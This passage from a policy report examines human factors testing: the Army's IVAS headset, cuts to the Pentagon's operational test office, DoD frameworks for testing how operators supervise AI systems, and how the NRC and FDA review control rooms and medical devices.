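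The soldier events revealed faults, and Microsoft improved the display and the reliability in response. But the events did not replace a comparison with the equipment soldiers already had, and the Army already had permission to buy 10,000 headsets by the time it made that comparison. Hawley's warning from the Patriot program applies here because people trying something new cannot easily predict how well they will perform with it.

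### The office that approves operational tests

Instruction 5000.95 sets no penalty for a program that neglects its operators, so DOT&E is the nearest thing to an outside enforcer. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over the M16 rifle in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. A service must submit its plan before an operational test, and DOT&E can object if, for example, the conditions are unrealistic. It then reports the results, including how the crews performed, to the secretary and to Congress.

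On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorized civilian staff from 126 positions to 30. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) says that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require. Only 106 of the 126 positions were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, so fewer people lost their jobs than the 96-position cut suggests. The office later recovered some positions, as the table shows for selected areas. The table's figures come from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) and, for the first total, Breaking Defense.

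| Authorized civilian positions | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 126 | 30 | 45 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Cyber assessment is nearly back to its old size, but land warfare, the area closest to soldiers' equipment, has about a quarter of its former positions.

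The number of programs the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. According to Military Times (2026), some programs left the list because they had finished testing, merged or been canceled, and others because the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary. The shorter list did not make up for the loss of staff. The office had about 2.1 programs per authorized civilian position before the cuts and 3.8 after the partial recovery, not counting the contractors who had also helped with the work.

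GAO's June 2026 audit found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors they had taken on more programs, some in unfamiliar fields. They lost access to test data for about two months when the department stopped work on a support contract. They also warned that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The staff had a stake in the matter, since they had lost colleagues and taken on more work, but they were also best placed to know what they no longer had time to check. GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault, though such a fault would be hard to find if nobody had tested for it.

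Programs like IVAS are especially vulnerable to losing oversight under an order to drop work that the law does not require. IVAS used the middle tier pathway, which includes some of the department's fastest programs and which the law does not explicitly place under DOT&E's oversight. As of February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programs on that pathway, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Staff told GAO that the services could use the pathway to avoid some operational testing.

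GAO suggested that Congress consider explicitly requiring oversight of these programs. In the defense act for fiscal 2026, Congress had already required the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. Congress also directed the department to report on the effects of the reorganization within 60 days of an appropriations law, but the department had not done so by May 2026. In an August letter released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of both armed services committees who oppose the cuts complained that DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. The public could learn from those reports that soldiers had fought better without IVAS.

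### The department's case for speed

The department argues that slow procurement also puts soldiers at risk. A unit that waits ten years for a perfect radio has to fight with the old one in the meantime. Hegseth said in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* says the department should move from a culture of compliance to one of speed. It calls for fewer managers of testing and more testers, and it leaves the services to oversee the testing of most programs. Hegseth's order projected savings of $300 million a year.

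Part of this case is strong. The old system did not reliably involve users or testers early, and GAO found in December 2025 that the department's policies for its main pathways largely failed to reflect the practice of involving testers early. Shorter cycles could get prototypes to soldiers sooner, as soldier-centered agile development requires. Ratanaphruks also finds the direction of the reforms encouraging, as long as the department turns human factors into enforceable requirements.

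The weaker part is the assumption that the services can check their own programs just as well. The Army ran most of the IVAS events, yet the clearest evidence against the headset came from the test whose plan DOT&E had approved. That test did not recover the money already spent, but it probably helped spare the Army from buying ten times as many headsets. Cutting independent testing also does not clearly trade one kind of risk for another, because accepting "acquisition risk" on a headset that makes soldiers slower to hit a target increases operational risk as well.

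### The end of the old requirements process

The department has also replaced the system that defined what a new weapon had to do. In August 2025 Hegseth and his deputy ordered the end of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, or JCIDS. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, dates the system's replacement to January 15, 2026. The services now set their own requirements, as they did 22 years earlier, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. A joint council ranks the military's most important operational problems each year, and a new board recommends funding to solve some of them.

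The JCIDS manual ranked HSI below the key performance parameters but directed the services to identify and address HSI in the analyses behind a requirement, according to the Department of Defense. Those provisions ended with the manual. Instruction 5000.95 still directs program managers to plan HSI work, but whether a requirement mentions the operator now depends largely on the service that writes it. The Army can still rely on its own HSI regulation.

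The strategy also makes technical experts accountable to program leaders and expects them to help reduce testing. That may stop experts from demanding needless tests, but it also makes it harder for them to resist a manager who is behind schedule. The Patriot specialists were already under heavy pressure to support a release they had doubts about.

The department also wants to replace the long study of alternatives at the start of a program with demonstrations of existing products and competing prototypes. This works better for some questions, because soldiers can judge a working headset better than a description of one. But with the Comanche, the Army's analysts found before the aircraft existed that a single pilot would be overloaded. By the time companies have built competing prototypes, they have usually decided how many people will operate them.

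## Human factors testing of military AI

The specialists who assessed Patriot checked its screens and controls, but nobody tested whether its crews could catch the computer's mistakes. In 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) published guidance on how to test for this in AI systems, announced on May 20 as one of four frameworks for planning tests (CDAO, 2024). The human systems integration (HSI) framework covers the people who use the AI, and the other three cover the model by itself, its integration into a larger system, and its performance in realistic missions.

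### Thirteen concepts to test

CDAO organized the HSI framework around the OODA loop, military strategist John Boyd's model of how a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts in a repeating cycle. Of the framework's 13 concepts, listed in the table below, the first seven concern what operators understand about their surroundings and the AI. The next three concern whether they decide to use the AI, and the last three how they control it. The middle column follows the summary in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government teams that test systems still in development. The right-hand column applies each concept to an invented example, an image classifier that draws boxes around vehicles in drone pictures for an intelligence analyst.

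| Concept | What testers should do | For the vehicle classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mental models | Find out how operators think the AI works and whether they can predict its behavior | Ask analysts whether it will get a picture right before they see its answer |
| Boundary awareness | Evaluate what operators know about its limits | Ask analysts to pick out the conditions, such as snow, in which it fails |
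| Situation awareness | Use measures other than operators' own reports | Hide the screen in mid-task and ask where the vehicles are |
| Information quality: objectivity | Compare the information's accuracy and uncertainty with what operators need | Check whether boxes marked "90 percent" are right 90 percent of the time |
| Information quality: utility | Test whether the information helps operators do their tasks | Compare analysts' reports with and without the boxes |
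| Information quality: interpretability | Measure whether operators understand it during surges in workload | Triple the flow of pictures and ask what a faint box means |
| Explainable AI | Measure how explanations affect decisions and mission performance | Show half the analysts which part of the picture led to each box |
| Trust and reliance | Measure trust in different conditions and compare it with the AI's performance | Count how many right and wrong boxes analysts accept in clear weather and in snow |
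| Emergence | Run unscripted exercises and follow up unexpected behavior | Watch whether analysts stop searching the areas without boxes |
| Workload | Measure it in normal and abnormal conditions | Time analysts while the classifier floods them with false alarms |
| Function allocation | Require the program to submit its division of work between person and machine | Check that somebody has the job of looking for missed vehicles |
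| Usability | Evaluate the parts during development and the whole in operational tests | Time how long it takes to reject a box |
| Training quality | Assess it with typical operators, not engineers, contractors or hand-picked crews | Test analysts from ordinary units after the standard course |

The rule about typical operators addresses a 1981 GAO complaint that contractors' technicians were running new weapons in early tests. CDAO suggests behavioral tests, surveys and interviews for most of the concepts, but acknowledges that several need new survey scales and that there are no ready-made measures for explanations or emergence. It also advises testers not to commit to measuring situation awareness unless they will have the resources for it.

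### From test question to measure

To test whether analysts report vehicles more accurately with a classifier than without it, and whether they notice when it is wrong, testers would recruit analysts from the units that will use it and show them pictures whose contents the testers already know. Half the analysts would work with the classifier and half without. The Army didn't make this kind of comparison for its IVAS headset until it had permission to buy thousands of them.

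The Department of Defense considers operators' trust in a system properly calibrated when their reliance on it matches its performance. Suppose the classifier's boxes are right 90 percent of the time in clear weather and 60 percent of the time in snow. If analysts accept 90 percent of the boxes in both conditions, their trust is badly calibrated because they have not adjusted to the drop in accuracy.

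But an overall match can also mislead. If 60 of 100 boxes drawn in snow are right, one analyst might accept exactly those 60, while another might accept 60 at random, on average 36 right and 24 wrong. Both rely on the classifier 60 percent of the time, which matches its accuracy, but only the first is a useful check on it. Testers therefore need to measure, for each condition, the share of right boxes that analysts accept and the share of wrong boxes that they reject.

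The other concepts help explain a bad result. If analysts accept wrong boxes in snow and do not know that the classifier performs poorly there, they need better training or a warning on the screen. If they do know, they may not have time to check, and the unit may need more analysts or fewer pictures.

### Judging the person and the model as one system

A more accurate model can produce worse results once people use it. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024), a report of an expert session at a conference in Seoul, gives the example of an AI that is 95 percent reliable but whose users struggle to make up for its failures. That AI may do worse in practice than one that is 90 percent reliable and works better with people.

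Some simple arithmetic shows how. For a yes-or-no judgment, let *r* be the share of answers the model gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the person catches, and *w* the share of its right answers that the person wrongly overrules. The pair is then right in this share of cases:

*r*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *r*)*c*

Suppose users of the 95 percent model catch a fifth of its errors and overrule 3 percent of its right answers. Together, they and the model are right about 93 percent of the time, worse than the model alone. If users of the 90 percent model catch 70 percent of its errors and overrule 1 percent of its right answers, they and the model are right about 96 percent of the time. A test of the model alone measures only *r*. David Helmer of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory told the session that many designs assume a person will fix the machine's errors, but that testers generally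 do not check this effectively and often ignore the chance that a person will overrule a correct machine.

The human contribution to a system's performance is hard to measure because people work slowly and few take part in tests. Testers can run a model on a million pictures overnight, but Helmer and colleagues say that most systems will be tested with tens of human participants at best. If 20 analysts each judge 100 pictures and the classifier is wrong on 5 percent of them, the test yields only 100 judgments on pictures the classifier got wrong. If the test covers ten conditions, such as snow, dusk and smoke, that leaves about ten of these judgments per condition. If analysts catch seven of the ten errors made in snow, their true detection rate there could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. Testers can plant extra errors to get more data, but analysts who see many more mistakes than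 usual may become more suspicious than they would be at work. Simulated operators would help, but according to Helmer nobody can yet validate such simulations.

The Department of Defense says testers need to know whether the person and the machine decided for valid reasons, as well as whether they got good results, because a test covers so few of the situations an AI will meet. For example, a classifier might find tanks by the tracks they leave in mud and fail on a paved road. The department therefore wants developers to build in instruments that record how the system reached its decisions, and it warns that program managers will have to pay for them in the contract. It also wants testers to examine how well person and machine share information, how they hand tasks to each other and where their attention goes, though it concedes that measures of this teamwork are still incomplete.

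Specialists and officials do not yet agree on what human-centered testing includes. In Seoul, most of the audience agreed that it means testing AI with operators in the setting where they will use it, but more disagreed than agreed that it involves measuring human performance. Only about a fifth of the audience worked in testing.

### Human Readiness Levels

CDAO's framework helps testers choose measurements. Human Readiness Levels, a nine-step scale in the 2021 US standard ANSI/HFES 400, are meant to help program managers judge whether a project's human factors work is far enough along for the project to continue. The scale is modeled on the technology readiness levels that NASA and the defense department use to rate a technology's maturity. *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) reported that the department was adopting the standard.

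| Level | Technology: what the developers have done | People: what the developers have done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed the basic principles | Observed and reported basic principles of how people behave and perform |
| 2 | Formulated a concept | Defined human-centered concepts and guidelines |
| 3 | Proved the concept by experiment | Set requirements for human performance and interaction |
| 4 | Tested components in a laboratory | Completed modeling, trade-off studies and tests of parts of the task |
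| 5 | Tested components in a relevant environment | Evaluated prototypes in simulations of parts of the mission |
| 6 | Demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment | Demonstrated the mature design in a realistic simulation or the actual environment |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype in its operational environment | Tested the design there with typical users and the system's hardware and software |
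| 8 | Completed and qualified the system | Tested and approved the completed system with typical users in mission operations |
| 9 | Used the system successfully in missions | Used it successfully across its range of operations while monitoring how people perform |

The two numbers are most informative when they differ. If a vehicle classifier has already flown on drones but analysts have only tried parts of the job on a mock-up, it is at level 7 for technology and level 4 for people. A manager who looked only at the first number would think the project was nearly finished. The department can still approve the project despite the low second number unless it requires a minimum level for approval.

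Yalim and Handley adapt the scale to AI by giving each level a technical and a social test. Their example is a machine learning model that ranks repair jobs from records of equipment failures, which engineers, technicians and managers tend to interpret differently. At level 1, the developers identify the records the model needs and study how staff do the job now. At level 2, they label and clean the records and choose design guidelines for the screens. At level 3, they select candidate models and decide how alerts will show staff which repairs are urgent. At level 4, they train the model and have staff try parts of the task on an early prototype. The example illustrates how to apply the levels but is not evidence that using them improves projects.

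Using a readiness scale also means assuming that progress lasts. If a developer replaces the model in a classifier that has reached level 8, the analysts have a component none of them has used. Yalim and Handley acknowledge that systems that keep learning are a challenge for the scale.

### What AI makes harder

Helmer argues that AI does not fundamentally change the purpose of testing and that many of AI's problems already exist in older systems. Patriot supports that view, since its crews trusted a computer that used no machine learning. But AI strains testing methods more than older systems do, in at least three ways.

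Updates can cause problems because operators learn how a particular version behaves. Suppose the first version of the classifier gets 10 pictures in 100 wrong, all in snow. Analysts learn to check snowy pictures and catch eight of the errors, so 98 of the 100 reports are right. The next version handles snow correctly and makes only seven errors, all on vehicles under camouflage netting. Analysts keep checking the snowy pictures and catch only one of the seven, so 94 reports are right. Tests of the model alone would have shown the improvement but missed the drop in the team's accuracy.

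Performance can also drift without an update when the surroundings change. The Department of Defense therefore recommends that testers set thresholds that trigger action and release a system to a few users first. It also recommends keeping the test team and its equipment after fielding, when programs would normally cut them. Operators often become less engaged as AI takes over their tasks, so the department suggests evaluating them again too. Michael Boardman of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory told the Seoul session that testers may have to repeat tests quickly, in the theater of war, whenever the setting or use changes.

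Testers also have to deal with unfamiliar errors. According to the Department of Defense, machine errors are hard for people to anticipate or diagnose because machines and people process information so differently. Conventional error analysis is therefore harder to apply to AI than to a connector that a mechanic might plug into the wrong socket. Small changes in the input can also produce large changes in the output. If a vehicle's brakes work at 20 and 40 miles an hour, an engineer can reasonably assume they work at 30, but a tester can't make the same assumption about a classifier, which might lose its accuracy because of a dirty camera lens.

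The department's answers include more test points, more unusual cases and unscripted exercises. It also discusses monitors that watch a system as it runs and step in if it misbehaves. If the monitor is a person, testers have to measure how quickly warnings reach that person and whether they can still monitor the system when overloaded, tired or bored. Tests can easily miss boredom, because a two-hour trial full of incidents doesn't reproduce a month of quiet shifts.

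Requirements are also hard to specify in advance. The Department of Defense points out that "detects targets as well as humans" could refer to the best human or the average one, and to peak or typical performance. The department's own AI principles, which say that systems must be responsible, traceable, reliable and governable, are hard to turn into precise requirements because there are few established measures for them. And if developers keep changing the model, operators have to change how they use it, so a detailed specification from the first year may no longer match the operators' work.

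The department expects testers to help by measuring performance more fully, so that programs can accept a shortfall on one requirement if they exceed another and the mission still succeeds. This is sensible for many technical features, but it could also let a program offset poor supervision by operators with a faster or more accurate model, as the Patriot program did unintentionally. One way to limit this risk is to leave the design open but set a minimum for human performance, such as analysts rejecting at least 80 percent of wrong boxes in every condition.

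### Human oversight in the software pathway

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the department's software pathway would help a program manager follow this advice. They invented a program that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and traced it through the pathway's planning phase. For comparison, they did the same with an ordinary program that works out fuel-efficient flight plans. They relied on about 20 policy documents, as they stood in November 2025.

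The guidance was rated on five concerns. "Explicit" means a policy gives a direct instruction, role, trigger or content requirement. "Partial" means it has relevant guidance that is too vague to apply consistently, and "Absent" means it has no useful guidance.

| Concern | Rating for the targeting AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and assurance | Explicit | Nothing, if the program also uses CDAO's guidance |
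| Data governance and rights | Partial | Rules on the origin, labeling and versions of training data |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data and model |
| Lifecycle management | Partial | Triggers for retraining and renewed approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | A decision gate |

The department has many principles on human oversight, covering accountability and the ability to switch a system off. But the pathway requires no document on oversight and sets no point before full development at which anyone must verify that operators can supervise the system. A program could therefore field a targeting AI without documented limits on its use or a technical means for a person to override it. Lugo and Davis found that ordinary usability and correctness checks are generally sufficient for the flight planner, because a person can check a route against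 known fuel, weight and weather figures. Operators of the targeting AI, however, have to supervise uncertain recommendations and recognize when the system is outside the conditions it can handle.

Lugo and Davis's ratings are the judgment of only one of them, the one with experience in defense acquisition. They cover only the planning phase of one invented program, so they are not evidence of how real programs behave. Lugo and Davis list Instruction 5000.95 as a source, but they rate human oversight mainly from the Defense Department's responsible-AI policies and do not work through the human systems integration (HSI) plan that the instruction requires. That plan could supply some of the missing paperwork, but it would probably not change the rating, because the instruction has no gate of its own that stops a program. Lugo and Davis recommend a separate track for AI within the software pathway,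 with set contents for its planning documents and reviews that cover oversight.

### Whether the guidance still applies

CDAO's frameworks and the 2025 guidebook are advisory. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has more authority because it sets policy and procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual came from the operational test office, which the Pentagon cut back the following year.

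On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy that puts speed first. It lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, presumably including the parts of the 2024 manual that go beyond the law. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that barriers in areas including testing would now be treated as operational risks.

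The strategy does not mention the HSI framework or the guidebook. DAU's log of policy changes, with entries up to April 8, 2026, still lists the guidebook and shows no replacement. The guidebook's chapter on requirements is out of date, though, because it follows the JCIDS process, which the department replaced in January. The framework's status is less certain because CDAO wrote it, and the strategy orders CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy's directives. The one "Explicit" rating that Lugo and Davis gave depends on CDAO's testing guidance, which the order also covers. They found the pathway's core documents less specific about AI, so the rating would probably fall if CDAO weakened or dropped that guidance.

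The Department of War also wants the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and plans to give leading models to its three million military and civilian staff. Thirty days might be enough to repeat a human factors test if the department already had the scenarios, the participants and results from the previous model. It is probably not enough to design a test from scratch, since the analyses that rescued the Fox vehicle took four months. The department also has less guidance for testing these models, because the guidebook leaves problems specific to generative AI to future editions.

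The strategy's call to give operators AI and collect their feedback within days suits human factors work. But it directs CDAO to judge success by how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions. Usage is a poor measure of how well people supervise the systems, because an analyst who accepts every box the classifier draws will still show high usage.

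## Human factors rules for nuclear control rooms and medical devices

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear plants, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether many medical devices can go on sale. Unlike the Pentagon, both agencies expect human factors work on products they do not buy, as a regulator of AI companies would.

### Three Mile Island and the rule that followed

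On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel went out when the system signaled the valve to close, and the operators wrongly concluded that the valve had closed. They misjudged the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the core melted. Analysts doing a task analysis would have asked how the operators could find out that the valve had failed to close.

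The NRC responded to the accident with a set of requirements. One, still in force, requires control rooms to reflect "state-of-the-art human factors principles". Others call for specific features, such as a console that shows the plant's main safety readings and an automatic signal when a safety system is bypassed. NRC reviewers use a manual called *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711). Its 2012 edition interprets "state-of-the-art" as the methods that specialists accept when a company prepares its plan, so expected practice can change without a change to the regulation.

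Companies comply because they cannot build or operate a commercial reactor without a license. The applicant has to show that its design is acceptable, so the NRC does not have to prove that it is dangerous. NUREG-0711 is not itself binding, and a company can propose another method, but it has to persuade the same reviewers.

The NRC reviews how a company designs a control room as well as the finished room. An early edition of its review manual, *Human factors engineering program review model*, gives two reasons. The earliest applications for approval of standard designs did not include the details of the control room, and many serious human factors problems arise early in design, as Promisel and colleagues found in four Army systems.

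### The twelve elements of a review

NUREG-0711 divides a review into 12 elements that follow a design from its first plan into operation. The company begins by setting up a human factors team with enough authority and a high enough position in the organization to influence the design. The team then reviews operating experience, which covers the problems people had with earlier plants and with any technology the designers want to use, such as touch screens.

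Next the team lists what the plant must do to stay safe, such as keeping the core covered with water, and assigns each function to people, to automatic systems or to both. Task analysis breaks the work assigned to people into steps. To deal with a relief valve that is stuck open, an operator must notice that pressure is falling, identify the open valve and close a backup valve, and each step needs its own alarm, reading or control. In the staffing analysis, the team groups these tasks into jobs and checks how many people the plant needs, what qualifications they need and whether their workload is acceptable.

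The company also has to identify the human actions that matter most to safety, partly by calculating how much each one affects the risk of an accident. Closing the backup valve would probably be on that list. Designers have to make errors in these actions unlikely and help operators notice and recover from any they make.

The screens and controls, written procedures and training all draw on these analyses. Reviewers also have a separate book of guidelines for screens and controls, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, which O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) updated.

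The company then checks the result in three ways. It confirms that operators have every alarm, reading and control the task analysis called for, and it compares the design with the guidelines. If even one display breaks a guideline, the company has to record a "human engineering discrepancy", the NRC's term for a flaw that the team must track and evaluate. Finally, the company tests the design with real crews.

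The last two elements apply once the plant is built. The company compares the plant with the design that passed the test, and it monitors how people perform so that the test's conclusions remain valid. The monitoring should catch changes like the Patriot crews' growing reliance on automatic mode.

### Licensed crews in a simulator

Integrated system validation tests the hardware, software, procedures and real crews together, usually in a simulator of the complete control room. The simulator has to reproduce the plant's displays, the delay between an action and its effect, and the noise, lighting and temperature.

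The company has to submit a detailed plan to the NRC, which will not accept a promise to work out the method later. The plan describes each scenario and lists the measurements that will decide whether the design passes. In a stuck-valve scenario, for example, it might require every crew to close the backup valve within ten minutes. Testers would also measure workload and situation awareness, but the company might use those results only to explain a failure. A pass mark can come from an engineering calculation, the performance of one or more existing systems, or expert judgment. A calculated limit is the firmest because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the design.

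Participants should resemble the plant's future staff, such as licensed operators, rather than trainers or engineers. The company must not pick crews known for good performance, or anyone who worked on the design or took part in earlier trials. Crews train until their performance is stable, but they do not practice the test scenarios. These conditions rule out the kind of test that Hawley called hollow.

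The testers must not have worked on the design, but they can work for the same company. They are therefore less independent than the Pentagon's operational test office, although NRC staff review their plan and results. If a crew misses a pass mark, the company must resolve the problem before the design can be accepted, a condition the defense rule does not include.

If a company later modifies the plant, the NRC expects a new validation of any change that may alter operators' tasks, make them more demanding or otherwise degrade performance, though minor changes may not need one. Because the criterion is the effect on operators rather than the technical size of the change, a small software update that takes a decision away from the operator could require a new validation, while a new pump with the same controls might not.

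The NRC asks companies to document the method's limits. A simulator does not reproduce the pressure to keep a plant running and earning money. Few crews take part, so the company also has to allow a margin for performance that varies more in the plant than in the test.

### Scaling the review for new reactors

The NRC designed NUREG-0711 for large water-cooled reactors. Some companies now want to build small reactors in factories, run them for years without refueling, automate them heavily or operate them without a traditional control room. The NRC has written new licensing rules for such designs, called Part 53. They are optional and took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

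NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) explains how reviewers should fit a review to a particular reactor. Reviewers describe the plant and how people will run it, then select the features most important to safety and most likely to cause people difficulty. For those features, they decide which of the 12 elements to examine and which standards to apply. A reactor that cools itself by natural physical processes could therefore face a much shorter review than one whose operators have to start pumps in an emergency.

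At every plant licensed to operate under Part 53, licensed operators must be able to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they are, according to eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, the online text of the regulation. The company must also explain which safety functions are assigned to people and which to automation, and the design must directly indicate whether relief valves are open or closed. Older rules fix the minimum number of licensed operators on a shift, but a Part 53 applicant proposes its own staffing plan for the NRC to approve. If safety depends on the operators, human factors analyses must support the proposed numbers.

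The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, objected that the rule was too prescriptive. It argued that if the regulation listed the elements of good practice, companies could not keep up with the state of the art until the NRC changed the regulation. In its published replies to comments, NRC (2026) answered that it had moved only small parts of the process from guidance into the regulation. Reviewers can assume a good deal about what operators do at existing plants, because those plants all work in similar ways, but not at plants with new designs.

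Hybrid Power Technologies, which commented many times on the proposal, made almost the opposite complaint. It called the requirements "astoundingly excessive" because they had no clear test of success and could extend to the whole plant. The NRC replied that a rule for every type of reactor cannot contain detailed criteria for each one, that its guidance supplies them, and that scaled reviews should take less time and money. This is reasonable, but companies still depend on the reviewers' judgment. The Pentagon's rule is just as flexible, but it leaves the judgment largely to the program's own managers. The NRC made one concession by dropping its demand that staffing plans state the number of maintenance and other support workers.

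### How the FDA reviews medical devices

The FDA also has power because companies must apply for its permission before they can sell many kinds of device. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, a presentation by FDA staff Hoste, Feng and Wiyor, traces the agency's authority over human factors to a regulation on how companies control their design work. The FDA has since replaced that regulation with one based on an international quality standard. The agency's detailed advice on human factors is guidance, which companies do not have to follow if another approach satisfies the law.

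FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) centers the process on critical tasks, which it defines as tasks that could cause serious harm to the patient or user (including compromised medical care) if done incorrectly or not at all. The agency tells companies to judge these tasks mainly by the severity of the potential harm, because the probability of a use error is very hard to estimate and companies often do not foresee an error until they watch people use the device.

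A company first identifies how using a device could cause harm, then changes the design to remove or reduce those risks, and finally tests whether people can use the finished device safely. The FDA revised its guidance in August 2026, but Research Collective, a consultancy that sells such testing, found that the revision mainly updated definitions and documentation and left this process unchanged.

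### An infusion pump

An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that somebody types in. A company designing one for hospitals and home use would start by describing the users and their surroundings. Intensive care nurses are trained and work under bright lights among many alarms, while a patient's husband may have had half an hour of instruction and need to read the screen in a dark bedroom.

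The team then lists every task and asks what would happen if the user got it wrong. Entering the rate is a critical task because typing 10 instead of 1.0 would deliver ten times the intended dose. Connecting the tube to the right line and responding to the alarm for a blocked tube are also critical, but coiling the power cord after use probably isn't.

Early user studies, which the FDA calls formative evaluations, come next. The team watches five nurses program a prototype, and two of them enter a rate without its decimal point because that key needs a firmer press than the others. The engineers fix the key and add a prompt to confirm any unusually high rate. In the next round, nurses press "confirm" without reading the prompt. The engineers then require the nurse to enter the rate again, so a typing mistake causes an overdose only if the nurse repeats it.

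Regulators strongly encourage these early studies but do not require them. Emergo by UL's *US HFRD Usability Testing* (2023) says that devices rarely pass the final test without at least one early round. Emergo sells usability tests, so it has an interest in saying this, but the pump example makes the claim plausible. The first fix created a problem that a company skipping the early rounds would have discovered only in the final test, when changes cost more.

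According to *What is an appropriate sample size?*, the FDA expects the final test to include at least 15 participants from each user group. A pump used by both nurses and home users therefore needs at least 15 of each. Participants use the finished design in a mock ward or bedroom, with the same instructions and training that real users would get. Observers record errors and then ask participants what they were thinking, because someone may have nearly made a mistake and recovered without anyone noticing.

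Fifteen people are enough to find common problems but not rare ones. If a flaw trips up a share *p* of users, and each participant tries the task once, the chance that at least one of *n* participants runs into it is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A flaw that affects 10 percent of users has a 79 percent chance of showing up among 15 people and a 41 percent chance among five. For a flaw that affects 1 percent, the chance among 15 people is only 14 percent. Even if all 15 nurses enter the rate correctly, the true error rate could be as high as about 18 percent. The FDA accordingly defines the final test as a way to identify errors that could cause serious harm, and the test provides little evidence of how often they will happen. This is a sensible use of 30 people, but a hospital that programs pumps thousands of times a week should not treat an error-free test as proof that errors are rare.

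### Errors, cost and delay

The evidence that either system has reduced errors is weak. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported some long-term gains in plant safety, especially in systems that need human involvement. It said the early efforts after Three Mile Island produced important insights but were fragmented and inconsistent. The industry also changed its training, procedures and equipment after 1979, so better plant safety would not show how much the control room reviews contributed. Reports of device errors are also hard to interpret, because they depend on people noticing mistakes and reporting them. The stronger argument for both systems is that they can find specific faults before anyone is exposed to them, as the Army's test of the Fox vehicle did.

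The cost is also hard to isolate. The NRC expects that Part 53 could significantly reduce the time and cost of bringing new reactors into service, but that forecast covers the whole framework and has no separate figure for human factors reviews. For a device company, costs rise with the number of user groups. A device for surgeons, nurses and home users needs at least 45 participants in the final test, and surgeons' time is expensive.

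Uncertainty about what regulators require can also cause delay. *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026), a regulatory specialist's post on a law firm's blog, notes that the FDA had asked for human factors information for years without always making clear which devices needed testing. The problem was worst on the 510(k) route, which is for devices that resemble ones already on sale. A company that guessed wrong might have to organize a test after applying. In May 2026 the FDA issued final guidance on what to submit, based on the device's risk (FDA, 2026). The guidance is much longer than the 2022 draft, though Lenz attributes much of the growth to sample reports and outlines that should help companies prepare.

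### The eye-disease AI in Thai clinics

Google developed an AI system that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared such a system with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening program. All the images were "gradable" (clear enough to assess), so the test showed how well the system read usable photographs but not how often a clinic could produce them.

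Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses using the system at 11 Thai clinics. Nurses often photographed patients' retinas in rooms that were not dark enough, and the system rejected about a fifth of the images as too poor to assess. Slow internet connections delayed the results. After a rejection, a patient might have to travel to a specialist even if the nurse saw nothing wrong. A test of accuracy on clear images could not have revealed these problems. At the time, as the National Academies committee noted, developers were not required to evaluate AI in real settings, and few did so voluntarily.

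The committee called the system unusable, but later results were better. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* covered 7,651 patients in the Thai program between December 2018 and March 2020 and found the system 94.7 percent accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. Specialists also read every image as a precaution, so the study does not show how well a clinic would do with the AI and no specialist. The researchers referred 31.5 percent of patients, including some whose images nobody could grade.

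Under the FDA's process, a company would have to describe the lighting and other conditions in which people will use its device. A final test in a realistic clinic might then have exposed the dark-room problem, but a test in a mock clinic with a fast connection would have missed the slow internet.

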